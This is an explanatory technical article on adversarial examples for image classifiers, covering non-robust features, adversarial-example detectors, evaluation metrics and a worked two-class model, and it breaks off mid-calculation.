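# Non-robust features and adversarial-example detectors: can one input fool a classifier and pass its detector?

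## Classifiers, detectors and what it means to fool both

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Some researchers try to make the model harder to mislead, while others leave it as it is and add a detector, a separate program that rejects suspicious inputs. Most of the evidence on both approaches comes from image classifiers.

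An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, contains small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and aeroplanes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A neural network uses those numbers to compute a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. In a system that also has a detector, this model is called the *primary classifier* because the system acts on its label.

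### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" after a change no viewer would notice. Each colour value changed by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

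With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a *perturbation budget*, ε, which is the largest change they allow under a stated distance. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8. Another common distance, L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

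The budget is an imperfect stand-in for "still looks the same". In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people also failed to classify much of the altered data that the best model got wrong. Some of the errors counted against a model may therefore involve images whose content has become unclear.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes matter because their effects add up. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, and the average weight has size m. If the attacker moves every value by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the sum, the total grows by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. Taking 96 values of average weight from zero to full brightness would have the same effect. Neural networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues think they behave linearly enough for the same thing to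 happen.

An attacker can find an adversarial example using the same tools that train a network. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would respond to a small rise in each colour value. These rates of change form the gradient, and one backward pass through the network yields all of them. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any value more than ε from its original back to that limit. The extra steps make the attack stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a hardened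 CIFAR-10 network that kept 56.1% accuracy against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

They had hardened that network by *adversarial training*, which turns the attacker's search into a teaching method. For each training image, the procedure searches within the budget for the altered version with the highest loss, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels that version correctly. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that solve

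min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is the change, y the correct label and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The method has a price: the hardened network labelled 87.3% of unchanged images correctly, while a wide network of the same family reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Results have improved a good deal since. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard RobustBench labels 93.6% of unchanged images correctly, and 75.28% when a standard set of attacks may change them by 8/255. Even so, about 18 images in every hundred get the right label only until someone alters them, and the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unchanged images.

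### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Faint changes can add up to a large effect, but this does not explain why a well-trained network gives weight to faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that these patterns are worth using because they predict the label on ordinary data. Standard training aims only at accuracy, and for that purpose a pattern people cannot see can be as useful as a visible feature such as an animal's ears.

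Their definitions concern a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A *feature* is any function f that turns an image x into a number, shifted and scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. A feature is *useful* if, for some ρ greater than zero,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

How furry an image looks is a useful feature for telling dogs (+1) from trucks (−1): the number tends to be positive for dogs and negative for trucks, so its product with the label is positive on average. A *robust feature* stays useful when an attacker picks the worst allowed change for each image separately. For some γ greater than zero,

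E[ inf over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where "inf" stands for the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful *non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, and fails the second.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) illustrates robustness with the colour of the sky. Suppose the top half of every aeroplane photograph is 60 steps bluer than some midpoint, and the top half of every frog photograph is 60 steps less blue. An attacker limited to 8 steps can reduce the 60 only to 52, so the feature's usefulness, scaled to start at 1, falls to 0.87.

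Suppose the aeroplane photographs came from a camera that makes the even rows of pixels 3 steps brighter than the odd rows, and the frog photographs came from one that makes them 3 steps darker. Nobody would see the stripes, but they separate the classes perfectly. An attacker can darken the even rows of an aeroplane photograph by 8 steps and brighten the odd rows by 8, which changes the difference from +3 to −13. The stripes' usefulness falls from 1 to about −4.3, so a classifier that relied on them would be confidently wrong.

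Goh derives the general rule behind both cases. For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights a,

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ.

The fraction compares how far a unit of budget can push the sum (‖a‖*) with how much the sum varies across ordinary images (‖a‖_Σ). For the sky the subtracted term is 8/60, and for the stripes it is 16/3. Goh also found a weakness in the definition. A blend of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even though the part that predicts the label is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this weakness but reply that their experiments, in which they trained classifiers on datasets built from non-robust features, rule out such blends as the explanation of their results.

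Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features. This would explain *transfer*, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. A *feature-based* adversarial example works by changing non-robust features present in the data, and it tends to fool other models too. A *model-specific* adversarial example, which some papers call an adversarial bug, exploits a flaw in one trained model and rarely fools others. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example is feature-based.

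### A detector beside the classifier

Adversarial training lowers accuracy and still leaves many images open to attack, so screening the inputs looks attractive. Tramèr (2022) observes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that researchers have largely regarded detection as the easier task, because a detector doesn't need to work out the correct label.

The usual arrangement, described by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, combines a fixed classifier f with a detector D that outputs 0 or 1 for every input. If D outputs 0, the system returns the classifier's label; if D outputs 1, it refuses to answer and hands the input to a fallback, such as a human reviewer. Most detectors score how suspicious an input is and reject everything above a threshold. Designers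 commonly set the threshold on unchanged images, before any test against attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, choose it so that the detector rejects about 5% of these images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, uses a target of 2%.

There are then three possible outcomes for an altered image. The system may accept it and label it correctly. The detector may reject it, whatever label the classifier would have given. Or the classifier may mislabel it and the detector may accept it. The attacker succeeds only in the third case, which requires the same image to fool the classifier and pass the detector.

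How hard it is to fool both depends on what the attacker knows. An *unaware attacker* targets the primary classifier and doesn't account for the detector. An *informed attacker* knows both fully, including the weights and the threshold, and can search for a change that fools both. In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) describe how an informed attacker can target a detector that treats low scores as suspicious. The attacker adds the score to the classifier's loss and runs the usual gradient search on the sum. A detector's score also depends on features of the image, and where these are non-robust, the attacker can reverse them too.

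Other attackers see only what the system returns. If it returns class probabilities, an attacker can send many slightly noisy copies of an image and estimate the gradient from those probabilities. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets a wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. An attacker who has the training data but no access to the model can train a substitute, attack that, and rely on transfer. Joe and colleagues concede that complete knowledge of a system is unrealistic, but they assume it in their tests so that they can examine a defence more thoroughly.

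### Measures of success

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 unchanged images, and the classifier labels 930 of them correctly. The detector rejects 50 images, including 40 that the classifier labeled correctly. The *false rejection rate*, the share of unchanged inputs that the detector rejects, is 5%. The system accepts and correctly labels 890 images (930 minus 40).

An attacker now works on those 890 and, for 445 of them, finds an altered version that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. The *attack success ratio* is 445 out of 890, or 50%. Published figures use different denominators. Joe and colleagues divide by the size of the whole data set, which would put the same result nearer 45%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far first collect altered images that mislead the classifier, then report the share that the detector accepts as a "bypass rate".

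*Robust accuracy with detection* measures the same events from the defender's side. Under Tramèr's definition, it is the share of images that the system accepts and labels correctly when unchanged, and either labels correctly or rejects after every allowed change. In the example, this is at most 445 out of 1,000 images, or 44.5%. Because of the requirement on unchanged images, a detector that rejects everything scores zero even though it stops every attack. The figure is an upper bound because a failed search does not prove that no successful change exists. A better attack could lower this figure but not raise it.

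Many papers instead sum up a detector in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guesswork gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUC can be misleading because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones nobody would use, such as those that reject half of all ordinary images. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, their detector had an AUC of 71.5% against an attack measured in L2 distance. At a threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary images, it caught only 2.4% of the adversarial ones, fewer than random rejection would have caught. With the class-by-class thresholds meant for actual use, it accepted 94.5% of them. Such a gap can arise when adversarial examples score higher than most ordinary images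 but lower than the few highest-scoring ones, because a practical threshold has to be set among those few.

The AUC is also limited because it describes one particular collection of adversarial examples. The attack success ratio shares this limitation when the attack is weak. *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection* (2019) uses AUC for attackers without access to the model and the attack success ratio for attackers with full access. This division is sensible because an informed attacker keeps searching until an altered image succeeds, rather than drawing from a fixed collection.

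### The question in exact terms

For an image x with correct label y, the question is whether any change δ exists such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) ≠ y and D(x + δ) = 0.

A search aimed at the classifier alone yields one δ that meets the first two conditions. Even if the detector rejects the resulting image, it may still accept another adversarial example made from the same photograph within the same budget. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can take up to 17 settings, from 8 steps down to 8 steps up, so the budget contains as many as 17^3072 versions of the photograph. Most of them may be harmless, but to protect the photograph, the detector has to reject every version that the classifier mislabels, which is the goal that Zhang and colleagues set for a certified detector.

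## Experiments on what adversarial changes contain

An adversarial image is harder for a detector to distinguish if the attacker's changes add features, because real photographs of the wrong class contain similar patterns. The main experiments test indirectly whether the changes contain such features, by training a new network only on adversarial examples and then checking whether it can label ordinary photographs.

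### Training on adversarial examples with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a widely used type of image network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training photograph x they then picked a target class t and searched for the small change that best persuaded the network that the photograph belonged to t:

x_adv = argmin over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x′, t).

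The search used projected gradient descent with 100 steps and an L2 budget of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values, that budget changes each one by about 2.3 on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file. They stored the altered photograph with t as its label. A frog altered towards "truck" was therefore labelled a truck in the new training set, although anyone looking at it would still see a frog.

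They built two such sets. In the random-target set, they drew the target label t at random, so the visible content of a photograph was unrelated to its new label. In the fixed-target set, they gave each class the label of the next one on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". They then trained a new network on each set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

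The network trained on the random-target set correctly labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs, and the one trained on the fixed-target set 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a collection of more detailed photographs grouped into nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for training on the originals.

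The fixed-target result is more surprising. A network that relied on visible shapes in that set would learn to label frogs as horses and would misclassify nearly every test photograph. To recognise real horses, the trained network had to learn features that they share with the altered frogs, and only the attacker's changes could have put those features in the frogs. The changes therefore carried information that predicts the labels of unaltered photographs.

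Two checks support this reading. Ilyas and colleagues retested the fixed-target network with the test labels shifted in the same way as the training labels. It matched only 16.2% of them, so it had followed the faint patterns more than the visible ones. They also rebuilt the training set by attacking an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on non-robust features. A new network trained on this set matched 5.8% of the correct test labels and 65.5% of the shifted ones, so, without useful faint patterns, it had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

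Goh raised an objection to the random-target result, which the original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), discuss in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, a cat labelled "cat" moves to 1.1 and a cat labelled "dog" to 0.9, while a dog labelled "cat" moves to −0.9 and a dog labelled "dog" to −1.1. The feature now averages +0.1 among images labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". A network could learn the right rule from this small difference in a robust feature. In the fixed-target set, every image labelled "dog" is a cat with a value of 0.9, so a network would learn the wrong rule from the feature. The lower figure, 43.7%, is therefore the better evidence for non-robust features. The same argument rules out Goh's blended features,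 since their robust part would stay tied to the wrong label.

The size of the effect varies considerably between laboratories. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10 and got 46.8% accuracy with random targets and 21.9% with fixed ones. Both figures are above chance, but the fixed-target accuracy is half that of the original experiment.

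Springer and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are stray artefacts of a data set or small parts of things people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They rebuilt the test photographs to keep only the features an adversarially trained network uses, then gave them to the networks trained on relabelled adversarial examples. If the faint patterns were unrelated to visible ones, these networks should have scored no better than chance, which was 10%. The random-target network scored between 21% and 24%, and the fixed-target network between 11% and 14%. The fixed-target network's margin over chance is small, but it is notable because visible features work against that network. At least some non-robust features seem to be entangled with robust ones, which may make it hard for a detector to measure the two separately.

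Ilyas and colleagues also used the fixed-target set to test whether shared features explain transfer. They trained five network designs on it and compared each design's accuracy on ordinary photographs with how often adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 fooled it. The designs that learned more from the set were also fooled more often. This pattern fits the shared-features explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

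### Adversarial examples that teach a new model nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples of a quite different kind. He trained one target network f on CIFAR-10 and ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack then looks for a change that lowers

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y).

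The first term pushes the target network's prediction towards the wrong class t. The other keeps the ten companions predicting the correct class y, which discourages any change that would push networks in general towards t. He compared this attack with standard projected gradient descent, limiting changes to 8/255 in L∞ distance, and repeated the fixed-target experiment with both attacks.

| Result at ε = 8/255 | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
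|---|---|---|
| Target network gives the wrong label t | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A freshly trained network also gives t | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the shifted labels after that training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The non-transferring examples almost never fooled the freshly trained network, even though it was not one of the ten companions and the attack had no direct information about it. A new network trained on these examples also learned nothing useful about real photographs. Its accuracy of 2.5% is what one would expect from a network that has learned to label frogs as horses. The contrast was similar with an L2 budget of 2.5, where transfer fell from 82.5% to 1.7% and the new network's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 33.2% to 2.8%.

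The standard attack's column also qualifies the original result. In Nakkiran's L∞ version, the new network agreed with the shifted labels more often than with the correct ones, 40.4% against 23.7%, so visible shapes influenced it more than the faint patterns did. Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse, 16.2% against 43.7%. Which kind of feature a network relies on more evidently depends on the budget, the distance and the details of training. An accuracy of 23.7% is still hard to explain unless the changes contain useful information.

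Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset that, he argues, contains no non-robust features. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple weighted sum of the pixels can separate the two classes even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels caused this weakness, and the network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data.

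In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's construction. They argue that as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features, fixing the flaws of individual networks will not eliminate the problem. They also count his result in their favour. Nakkiran selected examples that did not transfer, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful, as a link between transfer and useful features predicts. This argument has some force because the training test is separate from the selection. When they added his data to their comparison of five network designs, the new point lay close to the existing trend.

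The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both sides accept that standard projected gradient descent tends to change useful features, and that an attacker can avoid this. The practical difficulty for a detector's designer is that the attacker chooses how to search for adversarial examples.

### Features that depend on the way of training

In these experiments, a feature counts as useful if it helps a network that learns from labelled images. In 2023, Li, Wang and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether the same features also help networks trained by three methods that need no labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar internal descriptions to two altered copies of the same image. In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches. A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

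They first made a version of CIFAR-10 in which only non-robust features should predict the label. They altered one photograph, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary labelled-data network described it internally much as it described a second photograph, and gave it the second photograph's label. They then trained a network by each method on this version, put a simple classifier on top, and measured *relative usefulness*:

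accuracy after training on the extracted features ÷ accuracy after training on the original images.

With labelled training, the non-robust features scored 0.914. The score dropped to 0.512 for the diffusion model, 0.433 for contrastive learning and 0.307 for masked image modelling. Scores for robust features, extracted in a similar way from an adversarially trained network, varied much less, from 0.791 to 0.896 across all four methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust score fell from 0.645 with labels to between 0.074 and 0.141 without them.

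Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a way of training rather than "real" features. That conclusion may be too strong. Training a network to fill in missing patches involves no labels, so it does little to preserve faint patterns that are mainly useful for predicting labels. The low scores could be due as much to these methods discarding the patterns as to the patterns being less useful. The scores also don't overturn the earlier finding, because most image classifiers learn from labels, and the patterns are useful to those classifiers.

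Li and colleagues attacked networks trained by each of the four methods and tested the adversarial examples on the other networks. Examples transferred easily between ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3 when all three had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. An adversarial example is therefore "feature-based" only relative to some family of models. Two networks with different architectures may share nearly all their non-robust features if they learned from the same labels.

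### Measuring the mix

Nakkiran's attack shows that both kinds of example exist, but it doesn't say how often an ordinary attack produces each. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, propose a score for individual examples. They train N further copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and average the class probabilities that the copies assign:

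f̃(x) = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ(x).

The copies have the same design, training data and training procedure as the attacked network, so they should have learned much the same features, while their accidental flaws should differ. If an adversarial change alters features of the data, the averaged probabilities should shift a great deal. If it exploits a flaw of the attacked network alone, they should hardly move. The score is

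JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x_src) ‖ f̃(x_adv) ) / ρ(y_src, y_adv).

Here x_src is the original image and x_adv the altered one. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The divisor ρ is the average of this distance over pairs of ordinary images, one from the original class y_src and one from y_adv, the class the attacked network now reports. Dividing by ρ corrects for the larger distances that confident networks produce. For example, if the copies' outputs for ordinary frogs and ordinary trucks are 0.8 apart on average, a frog altered towards "truck" that shifts their output by 0.8 scores 1, because the shift is as large as the average difference between a real frog and a real truck. If it shifts their output by only 0.04, it scores 0.05, and the example is almost entirely specific to the attacked network.

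Crawford and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks for the house-number photographs of SVHN, with four extra copies for each dataset. They attacked with projected gradient descent towards a chosen wrong class, using 100 steps and an L∞ budget. They scored only the examples that changed the attacked network's label. The table gives the percentage of these examples that scored below 0.10, the loosest of their three thresholds for calling an example model-specific. Dashes mark budgets they did not report.

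| Budget ε | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, ordinary training | SVHN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, most successful adversarial examples were model-specific at a budget of 1/255, but almost none were at 8/255. A very small change can often exploit a flaw in one network but is too weak to reverse a feature that several networks share. When the budget is large enough to reverse shared features, the gradient search tends to do so. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features have the most influence on a network's loss during training, so the gradient leads towards them.

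The percentages for the adversarially trained networks are shares of a much smaller number of successful attacks. At 5/255, 42.8% of the successful examples on the CIFAR-10 network were model-specific, but that network still labelled 78.8% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training gave some protection against both model-specific and feature-based examples. The main change is that the attacker needs a far larger perturbation budget, around 32/255 on CIFAR-10, before feature-based examples make up nearly all the successes.

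The score relies on the assumption that repeated training runs learn similar features. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for designs and data sets where performance varies a lot between runs. They also think the two kinds lie at the ends of a continuous range. Because the score is essentially a measure of transfer, using it alone to prove that an example contains useful features would be circular, so they looked for independent signs of those features.

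In one test, they repeated the training experiment of Ilyas and colleagues and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. When they built the training sets with Nakkiran's attack instead, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, roughly chance.

The other sign was stability under small alterations to the image. Crawford and colleagues had trained on randomly altered copies of each photograph, as many designers do, using flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and slight changes of colour. A network trained this way should give the same answer before and after such alterations if it is responding to real features. They made standard and non-transferring adversarial examples at 16/255 and applied the alterations to both. The target label survived in 95.1% of the standard examples but only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones. Of all the non-transferring examples, 85.7% went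 back to the label of the source photograph.

When Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual examples, they found that a small step in a random direction raised it sharply for the model-specific ones. The loss around feature-based examples was about as smooth as around ordinary photographs. This led them to test sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. SAM reduced the share of successes scoring below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2% on CIFAR-10 at 3/255, and from 34.7% to 0.2% on SVHN at the same budget.

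SAM did not make the features harder to change. The average L∞ change needed to alter them on CIFAR-10 was 0.013, or about 3.3 steps out of 255, with or without SAM. For an adversarially trained network, it was 0.051, or about 13 steps. A defender can therefore remove many model-specific weaknesses without reducing the feature-based ones.

Crawford and colleagues also ran their own version of another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each photograph to keep only what an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without adversarial training. Under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.25, the new network had 48.2% accuracy, compared with 4.5% for an ordinary network. Later tests found less robustness. Li and colleagues found that at a budget of 0.5, a network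 of this type had 15.7% accuracy against projected gradient descent but only 3.7% against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the network had 42.2% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%.

At 8/255, fewer than one in ten successful examples scored below 0.10, which is evidence against model-specific flaws as the explanation, even though cleaning the data doesn't remove such flaws. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, because the robust ones in the rebuilt photographs are made up of smaller, fragile parts. That fits the entanglement that Springer and colleagues reported. It also suggests that cleaning a detector's training images isn't enough to rid it of non-robust features.

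### Biomedical images

The useful faint patterns in CIFAR-10 and SVHN could be accidents of how these small benchmark collections were assembled. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. They used an L∞ budget of 4/255 and reported balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

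Networks trained only on the relabelled adversarial examples beat chance on all five tasks. Accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The training images would have looked to a specialist like ordinary scans with the wrong diagnoses. The experiment had no separate fixed-target version, so the robust feature leakage that Goh described may have raised some of these scores.

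The team also measured how accuracy changes without non-robust features. An adversarially trained network scored 76.08% on ordinary PathMNIST images, against 88.55% for a network that could use all features. But when the team blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network did better, averaging 45.78% against 24.89%. Non-robust features thus improved accuracy only on images like those in the training set, and reduced it on the altered ones. A hospital that wants the highest accuracy on familiar scans has a reason to keep these features, even though they make the network vulnerable to attack.

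Mouton and colleagues tested one type of network on two-dimensional images of 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than clinical scans, and corrupted them artificially. So the study extends the finding to new subject matter more than to realistic conditions.

### What a second opinion could catch

One possible detector accepts an image only if a second, freshly trained network gives it the same label as the primary classifier. In Nakkiran's L∞ experiment, a fresh network gave the attacker's chosen label to 52.1% of the standard adversarial examples and 0.8% of the non-transferring ones, so this detector would have accepted about those proportions. Both networks mislabel the feature-based examples because both have learned to treat the altered patterns as evidence for the wrong class.

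A stability check would probably separate the non-transferring examples from the standard ones in a similar way. The check would alter each image slightly at random and reject it if the label changed. Going by Crawford and colleagues' figures, it would catch about 96% of the non-transferring examples and 5% of the standard ones.

Both calculations are inferences from experiments done for other purposes. Neither Nakkiran nor Crawford and colleagues ran a detector separately on model-specific and feature-based examples, and we can't tell from their figures how many ordinary photographs such rules would reject. Checking a second prediction probably exposes model-specific examples more easily than feature-based ones, but the size of the difference in a working detector is unknown.

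If the inference holds, checking inputs with a second network should help most at very small budgets, where model-specific examples are common. It should help least at budgets such as 8/255 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where a standard attack produces almost no model-specific examples. Training methods such as SAM would leave a larger share of the remaining successful attacks of the kind that a second network is less likely to catch, but they are still worth using because they stop some attacks altogether at small budgets.

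The choice of second model should matter too. Li and colleagues' transfer results suggest that a model trained in a different way is a better choice than one with a different architecture, at least when the attacker ignores the second model. An attacker without access to the second model can still respond to some extent by crafting examples on a slightly robust network. Springer and colleagues found that adversarial examples aimed at a particular wrong label transferred far better from such a network than from an ordinary one. An attacker with access to the second model can reverse Nakkiran's method and search for a change that pushes both models towards the same wrong label, which directly threatens detectors that compare two models.

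Most photographs apparently allow both model-specific and feature-based attacks. At 8/255, Nakkiran's attack produced a non-transferring example for 98.6% of the images he tried, while the standard attack on Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network succeeded on nearly every image and was almost always feature-based. A detector that blocks only model-specific attacks would therefore still leave the attacker feature-based ones.

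Feature-based examples have a weakness, because their faint patterns conflict with their visible ones. The frog altered towards "truck" still has a frog's outline, since the perturbation budget is too small to change the robust features, but its faint patterns now indicate a truck. A detector that could measure the two sets of features separately could look for this conflict, though an attacker who knows about the check can try to limit the conflict while still changing the label.

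## A worked model with separate feature sets

A detector can use different features from the classifier it protects, in the hope that an attacker who fools the classifier will not fool the detector. A small artificial task shows when this works. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. They did not study detectors, so the detector percentages below are new calculations from the task's definition, not published results.

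### The task

Each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and consists of 901 numbers instead of pixels:

- one robust feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise;
- 900 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1.

The attacker may change each number by up to 0.2 (an L∞ budget). These values follow the original paper, which uses 0.95 as its example and sets the budget to twice the mean of a weak feature.

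A single weak feature matches the label's sign only 54% of the time. Its usefulness, the average of the feature multiplied by the label, is 0.1. The attacker can lower that to 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the feature is non-robust. The robust feature has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the attacker can lower it only to 0.70. Moving the robust feature from 1 to 0.8 leaves its sign unchanged.

The primary classifier takes the average of the first 450 weak features and returns its sign. Averaging makes faint evidence reliable because the random parts largely cancel. The average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√450, or about 0.047, so its mean lies 0.1/0.047 = 2.12 standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. The chance that it has the correct sign is

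Φ(0.1 × √450) = Φ(2.12) = 98.3%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The classifier is wrong on the other 1.7% of inputs.

If the attacker moves each of these 450 features by 0.2 against the label, their average also moves by 0.2. The average then has mean −0.1y, and the classifier is wrong 98.3% of the time.

### A detector that reads other weak features

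Suppose the detector averages the remaining 450 weak features and rejects the input when the sign differs from the classifier's answer. The two averages share no features and their random parts are independent, so the probabilities multiply. On ordinary inputs, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

2 × 0.983 × 0.017 = 3.3%.

That is the false rejection rate. The system accepts and correctly labels 0.983 × 0.983 = 96.6% of ordinary inputs.

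An attacker who doesn't know about the detector shifts only the classifier's features. This usually makes the classifier wrong but leaves the detector's average right, and the system rejects 96.7% of the altered inputs. Only 1.7% get through with the wrong label, so the detector looks excellent if this is the only test.

An informed attacker shifts the other 450 features too. This requires no larger budget, because an L∞ budget limits each feature separately. Each average now has the wrong sign 98.3% of the time, so the system accepts 96.6% of the inputs with the wrong label and rejects 3.3%. Robust accuracy with detection is also 3.3%. It counts the inputs where both averages had the correct sign before the attack and at least one was more than 0.2 from zero, too far for the attacker to reverse.

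The rejection rate is the same for ordinary inputs and for inputs with both sets shifted because, as Tsipras and colleagues point out in proving their main theorem, a shift of 0.2 gives the weak features of one class exactly the distribution they have in the other. An altered +1 input has weak features with mean −0.1, just like an ordinary −1 input. Any detector that uses only weak features, however complicated, must therefore reject these altered inputs at the same overall rate as ordinary ones, and its AUC would be 50%, the same as guessing.

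### A detector that reads the robust feature

Now suppose the detector reads the robust feature instead and rejects the input when its sign differs from the classifier's answer. The attacker can still reverse the classifier's average but can't change the sign of the robust feature. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker needs an input whose robust feature was wrong from the start. The attack therefore succeeds on

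0.983 × 0.05 = 4.9% of inputs.

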